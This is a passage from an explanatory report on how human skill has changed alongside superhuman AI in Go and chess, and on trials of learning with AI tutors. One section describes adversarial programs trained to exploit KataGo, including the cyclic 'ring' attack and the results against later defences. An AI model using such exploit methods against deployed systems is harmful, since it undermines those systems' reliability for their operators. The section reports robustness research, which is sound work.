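Younger players also began to win more of their games against older players, rising from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of this increase would have happened anyway as the younger players matured, since a player who was 17 in 2015 was 21 by 2019. After allowing for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues estimate the gain at 2.4 percentage points, and they attribute only about a fifth of that to better opening moves.

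Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the best ones. The bottom fifth of players reduced their losses by up to 49.3%, and the top tenth by up to 44.8%. In the model, the two groups had nearly the same k, but the weaker players gained more points because they started with larger losses. This narrowed the gap between the best professionals and the rest. The figures show no sign that the best players had reached a ceiling by 2019, at least in the opening.

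### Learning from a weaker machine

Chess players could practise with computers long before any computer could beat the world champion. Western Europeans could get these machines from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this twelve-year gap to compare players who had access with players who did not, a comparison that has no equivalent in Go.

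According to Choi and colleagues, the study followed about 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000 and found that chess computers improved the results of players who were weaker than the machines, especially those who had few people to practise with. Choi and colleagues don't give the size of the effect, so it can't be compared with the improvement in Go. Soviet and Western players also differed in many ways besides their computers, including how their countries trained them.

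Go had weak programs too, such as Crazy Stone, which had an Elo rating just under 2,000 when the best humans were at about 3,800. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after its 2015 release. This is consistent with the chess study, since every professional was much stronger than the program. When Go programs overtook all human players in 2017, players at every level improved.

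More practice alone therefore does not seem to explain what happened in Go. Professionals already had plenty of good opponents, but they had no one who could reliably tell them which move was better in any given position.

### How professionals train now

Fan Hui, the European champion, lost five private games to AlphaGo months before Lee Sedol's match. According to Scientific American, he said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking then rose sharply.

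The top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, has used engines since 2017. In newspaper interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, he describes looking up the engine's suggestions, studying how the winning chance changes with each move, and predicting what opponents will play early in the game. Professionals used to review their games together and argue about where the mistakes were. Shin says engines have made this "almost meaningless", because they show at once which move lost the game and how much it reduced the winning chance.

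Engines now also show players more than who is winning. Fanatical Futurist (2026) reports that KataGo, the program South Korean professionals use most, predicts who will own each point on the board. It has overturned some very old rules of thumb, such as the belief that invading a corner early gives up more than it gains.

Go players' daily training now consists largely of reproducing KataGo's moves, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as the engine 37.5% of the time, the highest rate of any professional and almost a third above the average. It argues that he won his 2026 handicap match against KataGo by giving up playing like the engine.

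The 37% figure is less informative than it looks. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of the moves in their archive matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those games were played before anyone could study with it. The two figures must measure different things, perhaps because they cover different parts of the game or gave the engine different amounts of thinking time. Any competent player will match the engine when there is only one sensible move, and a move that doesn't match may be almost as good. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless it has risen over time.

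Choi and colleagues found that, in the opening, matches with the engine's single best move increased by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. For moves in the engine's top five, the difference was only 1.8 points. Players who had developed better judgement would presumably have moved towards all the good options, so it looks more like the younger players learned specific moves.

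### Memorising and understanding

Sceptics in the Go world complain that professionals have memorised the engine's openings without understanding them. In their view, professionals have improved only in the first 60 moves, when they can still follow lines they have studied, and play no better than before once the game leaves those lines. An engine shows which move is best but doesn't explain why. Players can easily find its suggestion obvious and wrongly believe they would have thought of it.

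Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised moves, and concluded that memorisation did not fully explain the improvement. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves also got better after 2016. This supports their conclusion, but players could have memorised KataGo's second choice or another engine's first choice.

They also found that quality rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the archive, so players could not have memorised the whole position. But one corner of a new position can still be familiar. Two players might follow a memorised sequence in the bottom left that thousands of others have played, and the game would still count as new because the other corners are different.

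A better test is how players reply when an opponent departs from the engine's best line, since someone who had memorised only that line wouldn't know what to play. Shin and colleagues found that these replies had improved too. Professionals surely also study the more common departures, so memorisation could still explain all of the improvement, but that is harder to believe.

As the sceptics say, the gains shrink as the game goes on. When Choi and colleagues extended their analysis from the first 30 moves to the first 180, the extra improvement of younger players fell from 0.203 points a move to 0.050. If every game lasted at least 180 moves, this implies an advantage of only about 0.02 points a move after move 30, a tenth of that in the first 30 moves. They also found the greatest improvement in games between two young players, where both sides were most likely to follow lines they had studied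 with an engine.

Gains after the opening might look small for two other reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest that people had most to learn about the opening, because the board is nearly empty and it's very hard to calculate what will happen. Mistakes also affect the chances of winning less once one player is well ahead. The records show no large improvement by professionals after the opening, but they don't rule out a small one.

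Memorised moves still count as knowledge, and professionals learned openings by heart from teachers and books long before engines existed. But understanding an engine's moves does more to help people keep pace than memorising them, because a player who understands why a move works can use the idea in positions new to both the player and the engine, without having to consult the engine again.

### Convergence on the engine's patterns

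DeepMind (2017) quoted a player who said AlphaGo's play made players "feel more free". Digital Watch reports that many players and fans now find the openings repetitive.

The records support this complaint for corner sequences. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and identified the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns had made up 8% to 13% of the total. After engines became available, the top four's share rose to 37%. The most popular pattern of the AI era had been almost unknown before, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total.

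The researchers also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists apply to markets. They calculated it by squaring each pattern's share and adding the results. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

The engine rates the new patterns as better because they leave the two players more evenly balanced. The best professionals adopted them most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* attributes the difference to stronger players' better understanding, because the engine gives no reasons and a player needs considerable skill to work out how to continue after the pattern ends. Weaker professionals still improved slightly more. They copied less of the new theory but had more mistakes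 to correct.

Beheim found a less dramatic change in a much longer record, 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. He looked at the first two moves of each game. Allowing for board symmetry, there are 16,902 ways to play them, but professionals have used only 256, and just eight of those account for 90% of games. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, and then the rate of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and increased moderately when the engines arrived.

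Beheim takes this as a sign that AI brought gradual change and that human and machine play had largely converged. Players in the early 1930s, who had no computers, tried a much wider variety of radical openings, most of which later died out. But two moves are weak evidence, because players can open traditionally and then follow an engine's pattern in every corner.

Shin and colleagues found more novelty, while *The dual edges of AI* found less variety. Both findings can be true because a new pattern makes games novel when professionals first adopt it, even if they all adopt the same one. Professionals can also combine a small number of corner patterns in many ways across the board.

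Convergence could make professionals more dependent on engines for new ideas. When everyone prepares with the same program, a player who tries something different usually plays a worse move, and the next engine will probably find any improvement before a human does. But standard openings also save time. *The dual edges of AI* found that players now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later parts of the game, where they have to think for themselves.

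### More complicated positions

Cerioli and colleagues looked at these later parts of the game to see whether professionals now cope with more complicated positions. A position is complicated if a single stone can change what happens to several distant groups, so that a player can't deal with each area of the board separately.

To measure this, the researchers placed a stone on a random empty point and had KataGo re-estimate who would end up owning each part of the board. They repeated this several times for each position and noted which groups of stones and disputed areas were affected together. From these connections they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when many parts of the board strongly depend on each other.

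Tension in major tournament games was fairly level from 1980 to 2007. It rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, professional games have had only slightly less tension than those Leela Zero plays against itself. Tension is highest in the middle of the game, when no two games are alike, so the change is not confined to memorised corner patterns.

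Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned this style from AI, but the dates only partly support this. They link the rise after 2008 to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals could easily beat Crazy Stone and had little reason to imitate it, and Choi and colleagues found no sign that it improved professionals' openings. The spread of online play and large game databases, which Beheim describes, might explain the start of the rise just as well. The engines more plausibly explain the peak after 2016. With only about 150 games for each four-year period, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

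Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Beginners have the highest tension of any human players because they get into tangled, close-range fights and lose many stones. Tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues argue that professionals create a different kind of tension by keeping several distant parts of the board unsettled at once and coordinating their moves across them.

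Professionals play these positions less well than programs do. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory by KataGo's estimate, and included only moves made while both sides had at least a 10% chance of winning. Without the 10% cutoff, programs appeared to make four times as many errors as humans, because they give away points when they are certain to win and play on when they are certain to lose.

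In these close positions, professionals since 2016 made errors on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of programs from computer tournaments. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate was between 5% and 10% from move 80 to move 150 and reached nearly 15% between moves 170 and 190, while the programs' rate stayed low throughout. Tiredness and lack of time may partly explain the professionals' errors, along with the difficulty of the positions.

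Cerioli and colleagues give no comparable figures for professionals before 2016, so these late errors may have become rarer or more common since engines arrived. The programs in the comparison also ranged from amateur strength to superhuman, so the best engines would probably make even fewer errors than the group did.

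## Handicap matches: how large the remaining gap is

Professional Go players make better moves than they did before 2016, but their error rates don't show how they would fare in a match against an engine. The handicap they would need for an even match measures that more directly, and if it shrinks over the years, people are gaining on the engines.

Nobody has yet measured the gap between human players and Go programs consistently over several years. There are only scattered handicap matches, with different players, programs and time limits. The best documented is Shin Jin-seo's win against KataGo in July 2026.

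### What two stones are worth

Shin started each game with two stones on the board. In *go lives*, Lantz calls this "only a slight advantage", roughly one extra move at the start. Live in the Future compares it to giving a grandmaster a rook, which is an enormous advantage in chess.

In an even game Black moves first, and White gets about seven points in compensation, so moving first must be worth about seven points. A player who passed on the first turn would go from seven points ahead to seven behind, a loss of 14. In a two-stone game Black gets the extra move and White usually gets almost no compensation, so Black starts about 21 points ahead, seven for moving first and 14 for the extra move. Reports of the match gave slightly lower figures, from 17 to 18.5. According to Live in the Future, professional games often end with a margin of three to five points, so this is a large head start.

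Shin's estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the final game assumed that both sides would play about as well as KataGo, so it was not a forecast for a human player.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo* (2026), an AI-written news brief, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Those are powerful consumer cards, but a Go program could be given far more computing power.

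The organisers meant the stones and the extra time to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), but few people in the Go world expected the chances to be equal. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026) cites Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and that one win for Shin would have counted as a success. Shin, who had chosen the two stones himself, told Busan Ilbo that the match had felt like a wall, but that he grew more confident as he prepared (*신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, 2026). He worked on his strategy for more than a month, according to *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026).

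Shin lost the first game, on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that KataGo surprised him with an early move. According to Live in the Future, he attacked early and met a devastating counter-attack. Shin said after the series that when he simply copied AI moves, he got into heavy fighting and often lost easily.

For the second game, on 19 July, he chose a long, well-studied corner sequence known as Mi's flying dagger. Professionals regard the outcome of such a sequence as roughly balanced, so playing it out preserved his lead while using up a good part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The middle of the game was harder. 羊城晚报 quotes Shin as saying he thought at one point that he would lose, although according to DoNews his estimated winning chance never fell below 89%. He may have been too pessimistic, or the position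 may have been safe only for a player who could find every right reply. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

KataGo opened the third game differently, but Shin kept it quiet. Guancha describes a contest over territory with no major fighting. Shin attacked at move 80, built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre and turned it into territory. He told Busan Ilbo that before move 100 he already felt sure of winning, because each side's territory no longer seemed likely to change much. From then on he played safe, repeatedly counting the score, and won by 11.5 points.

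Humans also avoid fights for psychological reasons. 羊城晚报 notes that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent tends to assume it has already worked out the answer. The human may then back down even when the engine has made a mistake.

Shin told Busan Ilbo the next day, "I don't think I won." He said that people playing their best can barely hold out against the engine on even terms. He most valued having become convinced that the gap can be narrowed. He also said that AI is something to understand rather than imitate.

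Some headlines were less careful and left out the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* suggests that the best human is now better than the engine. The omission can also mislead when the human loses. After the first game, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) described an AI wall that even Shin could not get over. That headline didn't mention the stones either, although losing with such a large head start is a worse result than losing an even game.

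### How much three games can show

Two wins out of three are very weak evidence about how often Shin would win in the long run. If his chance of winning each game were only one in four, he would still win a three-game match about 16% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning a game runs from 9% to 99%. So two stones may be close to the right head start for him under these conditions, or may be one too few or too many.

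Live in the Future estimates the gap by subtracting Shin's winning margin from his head start. By this measure, KataGo was at least 18 points better than Shin in the first game, about 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. It describes the figures as directional rather than precise, but even the direction may be unreliable. A player who is winning gives up points on purpose to avoid risk, so the final margin doesn't measure how well the player could have done. Shin also cannot have halved the gap in two days, as the second and third figures would imply.

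Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect". He said that when it fell behind, it did not play risky moves that were unlikely to work. A strong human who gives a handicap complicates the position and waits for the weaker player to make a mistake. Live in the Future adds that KataGo has had little training in handicap play. For both reasons, two stones may understate how much better KataGo is at ordinary Go.

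### Whether the head start has shrunk

Early matches between professionals and superhuman programs were mostly played without a handicap, so they are little help in measuring the gap. An updated AlphaGo won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading players (Fortune, 2017). If those players had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would still have lost all 60 about one time in twenty. By the Elo formula, a 5% chance corresponds to a difference of a little over 500 points. The 60 wins are consistent with a true gap of 600 points or of 2,000.

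Shin lost to HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN, in January 2019, when he was 18. He told Aju News that his generation of professionals would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard. In December that year, Lee Sedol played HanDol in his retirement match. He won one of the two games in which he had two handicap stones, after the program missed a capture, and lost the other handicap game and a game on even terms.

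In April 2026 a little-known AI project code-named BlueSpot held a public test against professionals. The organisers changed the handicap from game to game, as Vietnam Investment Review's *BlueSpot AI Revealed Decade After AlphaGo* had announced. In *Code Name*, forum contributor xela (2026) tallied the results from the game records.

| Match | Head start | Human wins | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|
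| Lee Sedol against HanDol, December 2019 | 2 stones | 1 | 1 |
| Professionals against BlueSpot, April 2026 | 3 stones | 0 | 1 |
| | 4 stones | 1 | 0 |
| | 5 stones | 1 | 2 |
| | 6 stones | 2 | 0 |
| Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026 | 2 stones | 2 | 1 |

Between April and July, the handicap that humans needed appears to fall from about five stones to two, or by roughly 40 points. That is more than anyone could learn in three months, and the matches differed in ways that make them hard to compare. The professionals in April had five minutes each plus a few 30-second periods, and their only loss with three stones was on time. Shin had five hours. He is also the best player in the world, while xela couldn't find out who the April professionals were. The programs were different too.

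Comparing 2019 with 2026 gives weak evidence that the gap, as the gap model defines it, has levelled off. Lee and Shin both did reasonably well with two stones, and KataGo in 2026 was probably a good deal stronger than HanDol had been. If so, the best human play improved by about as much as the engines did. But the comparison rests on five games between different people and different programs, a blunder by HanDol decided one of Lee's two games, and White's compensation may have differed between the matches. Other evidence suggests a larger gap. Xela, judging from games that a professional named Nakane played against KataGo in 2024, expected professionals to need three or four stones.

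Lee has no doubt that people have improved. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (Financial News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he described the difference between himself and Shin as "heaven and earth" and said he would now need a handicap against him. He attributed this to AI, and said that understanding even three out of ten AI moves is enough to make someone a top player. But Lee retired in 2019, so some of the difference must come from age and lack of practice. Live in the Future puts Shin's rating 157 points above Lee's in 2016, which by the Elo formula gives Shin an expected score of 71%. A player with an expected score of 29% would not normally need extra stones.

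DeepMind retired AlphaGo, so nobody can find out whether Shin would now beat the version that beat Lee. But KataGo's older networks are still available, so a better test would be for professionals to play an old version and the current one with the same hardware and time limits. The head start they needed against the old version would show how much people had improved, and the difference between the two head starts would show how much the engine had. There will probably be a successor to Shin's match in 2027. Live in the Future reports that the organisers want to make its terms more even, which may be fairer to the players but will make the results harder to compare.

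### Chess: playing without a knight

Chess engines have been ahead of people for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best engines now win or draw almost every even game against a human.

In 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, by 2.5 to 1.5 after giving him small head starts such as a pawn. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in games that it started without a knight. From 2024, the volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play as KataGo did, put versions online that play without a knight, a rook or the queen. The version without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

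Taken literally, these results mean that the gap between engines and grandmasters grew from less than a knight to more than a knight in four years, though this is probably due more to specialised training than to better general play. A standard engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a knight down, it evaluates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing one that sets a human difficult problems. Leela's special versions were trained on positions with a piece missing. They choose moves as if the opponent is weaker than they are, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated.

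Grandmasters also tend to do better in these games when they have longer to think, because with an extra knight they mainly need to avoid blunders. The measured gap in chess therefore depends on the time limit and on whether the engine has practised giving odds. Shin might well need more than two stones against a Go program trained the way Leela was.

Ratings seem to offer a simpler comparison. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014, and it still stood in 2025. Over the same period, the best engines gained roughly 300 points or more on the main computer lists, reaching about 3600. Judging by these ratings, the best human players appear not to have improved while engines did.

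Carlsen's rating record cannot show whether the best players of 2025 would have beaten those of 2014, because ratings stay the same when every grandmaster improves equally.

The human and engine rating scales also have no fixed connection. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, so the absolute number is a convention. The people who run the engine lists chose a starting level with human ratings in mind, but engines have played very few serious games against people since then. They play each other on standard hardware, often from opening positions the testers chose. The gap of about 700 points between Carlsen and the best engines would give him an expected score of roughly 2%. Nobody knows whether that is right, and it would take hundreds of games to find out.

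### A flaw in KataGo

Shin needed a head start because he was trying to beat KataGo by playing good Go. Some much weaker players have beaten it on even terms by exploiting a flaw.

Researchers found the flaw by training a program specifically to defeat KataGo, a method called adversarial training. *Champion Model Is No Go* explains that this program looked ahead by using its own network to predict its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Whenever it won half its games, the researchers matched it against a version of KataGo that had trained for longer.

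In the first successful attack, the attacker secured one corner and scattered a few easily captured stones elsewhere. KataGo evaluated the game as won and passed without removing those stones. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under the scoring rules in use the stray stones kept KataGo's territory from counting. This worked more than 99% of the time against KataGo with its look-ahead switched off, when it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. But a moderately skilled human could beat the attacker, and many Go players felt that the trick had more to do with scoring rules than with Go.

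The second attack was harder to dismiss. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, playing elsewhere between these moves. A decent club player would see the danger, but KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the loss of so many stones decides the game.

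People could learn this method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. PC Gamer was therefore wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against KataGo's own defence, 81% against the repeated training and 78% against the new network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

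None of this brings people level with KataGo in general. Ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat weaker ones too, but the attackers beat KataGo and lose to amateurs. If players were ranked only by results against KataGo, Pelrine would be far above Shin, who would beat him easily. An exploit also stops working once someone repairs the flaw, unlike general skill at Go, which helps against every opponent.

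Pelrine nevertheless won by learning from AI. Professionals had studied with KataGo every day for years without making the flaw widely known. It took another program, with access to KataGo's network and a very large number of practice games, to expose it. A person could then understand the idea and use it unaided.

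## Learning experiments: whether using AI leaves people more skilled

Go professionals study engines to play better without them, but most people use AI to get work done, and anything they learn is a by-product. Professional Go also has no control group.

Experiments can test whether using AI leaves people more skilled. Researchers randomly assign people to learn something with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able at the start, so a clear difference in their scores is probably due to the AI. Researchers remove the AI before the test because a student who pastes in a chatbot's answers can get full marks and learn nothing.

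It is hard to keep a control group away from AI. In a pilot study described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. This makes the two groups more alike, so an unsupervised trial will tend to understate the effect of AI, whether good or bad.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, which tested GPT-4 tutoring with high-school mathematics students at a large Turkish school in the autumn of 2023. It included nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. They had four 90-minute practice sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Some students practised without AI, some used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others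 used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. All of them then took a test without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Test grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes. If students without AI had averaged 50 marks on the test, the chatbot group would have averaged 41.5.

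Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Users of the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice grades, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than classmates who had practised alone. Teachers who saw only the practice grades would have thought that both tools worked.

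A much larger study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, which tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months, found a similar pattern in homework. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports that AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, while closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, because pupils who use AI may differ from those who don't. But unlike the Turkish trial, it covers ordinary schoolwork over years.

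### Trials in which AI users learned more

University students learned more with an AI tutor than in class in a trial by Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. The 194 students, all taking a physics course at Harvard, each studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, with half using the tutor first. On tests straight after the lessons, the typical gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, and most students spent less time on the tutor lesson.

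This result is impressive because the comparison was with good teaching rather than a textbook. The researchers had put a lot of work into the tutor. They gave it worked solutions so it would not have to find the answers itself, and told it to take students through one step at a time. But the trial covered only two lessons, and part of the gain might have come from letting students at home go at their own pace.

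In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to everyday use. People practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool that would improve the text. A day later, those who had used the tool wrote better letters on their own than those who hadn't, even though they had spent less time practising and typed less. Forecasters had expected the AI to hinder learning. In a further experiment, people who saw an AI-written letter but could not edit it improved as much as those who had practised with the tool.

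Cover letter writing may be unusually easy to learn this way, because people can reuse most features of a good letter in their next one. Seeing the answer to one equation helps very little with solving a different one.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, all under supervision. Students with access to ordinary AI tools did better on a knowledge test immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The immediate gain was 0.27 standard deviations in the July version of the paper, which would lift an average student above about 61% of those without AI. When the AI group later wrote without help, their writing was clearer and more relevant than the other students', but no better overall.

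A week later, students who had used AI as a tutor had kept their gains, while the gains had faded among those who had let it write the essay. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic.

A trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke also found that AI improved learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* (190researchblog) reports that 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and a GPT-4 tutor. Access to the tutor did not stop students from reading the book. The students were paid for good exam results, which gave them a reason to learn that people finishing a routine assignment often lack.

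### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main trial involved 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

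The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 points is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. People without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The two groups differed most on questions about finding bugs, which is a concern for companies that expect programmers to check AI-written code.

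Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
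| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The scores in the table average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly two-thirds. So people who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations with their code, learned about as much as they would have without AI. Only two people seem to have learned more, which is too few to prove anything.

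The table also can't show that asking for explanations caused the better scores. A programmer who already partly understood the library would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, and one who was lost would be more likely to keep asking for fixes. The participants also had little reason to learn, because they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could.

### The Stanford review

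By 2026 there were enough trials to look for a pattern. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford maintain a collection of research relevant to AI in schools. In November 2026 they reported that 52 of its 1,686 papers were strong enough to test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Many of the others weren't meant to, since the collection includes surveys and reviews. A language model did the first round of screening and may have missed some good trials.

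The review separates using AI to understand new material from using it to produce work. Producing work with AI often reduced what students could do later without it. For example, Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with AI finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

One of the review's studies compared written problems with problems that involve a graph in an American online mathematics course. Students can paste the written problems into a chatbot much more easily. After ChatGPT came out, they began to spend less time practising the written problems than the graph problems, and they did worse on the written ones in supervised tests. Because the same students did both kinds, a general decline in ability or motivation would not explain the difference.

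The evidence for using AI to understand things is more favorable but still mixed. Several trials found immediate gains, while others found that an AI tutor was no better than ordinary reading or an online practice program. In some cases students enjoyed the AI more but didn't learn more from it. Walker and colleagues conclude that neither kind of use helps consistently.

Their contrast between explaining and doing the work is plausible, and it fits both the results from Turkey and those of Contractor and Reyes. But it also partly compares different students and different subjects. To test it properly, researchers would have to assign some students to ask only for explanations and others only for finished work, and make sure that they did.

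### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In all of these trials, people learned things that other people already knew. To keep pace with a superhuman system, they would also have to learn things from it that no person knows yet. AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind trained by self-play, can't explain its moves in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted some of its knowledge and taught it to grandmasters.

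AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, its activations. While choosing a move, the program looks ahead along many possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and one that it rejected, and searched for a set of weights v such that, at each step,

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Here z is the list of activations for a position, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sum therefore measures something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method also keeps as many weights as possible at zero, so that a concept includes only the activations it needs. The method doesn't show what the concept means in chess terms.

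This produced far too many candidates, most of them well known or useful in only one position. To find more new concepts, the researchers worked with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that initially agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

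For the rest, the researchers tried to reconstruct v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles without labels or explanations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

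| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the natural move develops a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king. It then retreats the bishop to the natural square, and several moves later the weakness makes it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. A grandmaster called another idea from the same concept "not natural".

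The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

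More seriously, the trial had no control group. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have realised that the answers were usually strange-looking moves and started looking for them. The researchers mention both possibilities and call the work a proof of concept. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

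Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the very best players can learn from a machine something that human games do not already contain. The teaching took a lot of preparation, in which Schut and colleagues used access to AlphaZero's internal workings to gather several positions that share an idea. By contrast, a Go professional who consults KataGo sees the best move in one position and has to guess which other positions it applies to.

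### Who learns from chess feedback

*Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined how about 52,000 players on an online chess site used an engine's analysis of their finished games. Players asked for this feedback more often after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on failures helped them and feedback on successes made their later play slightly worse.

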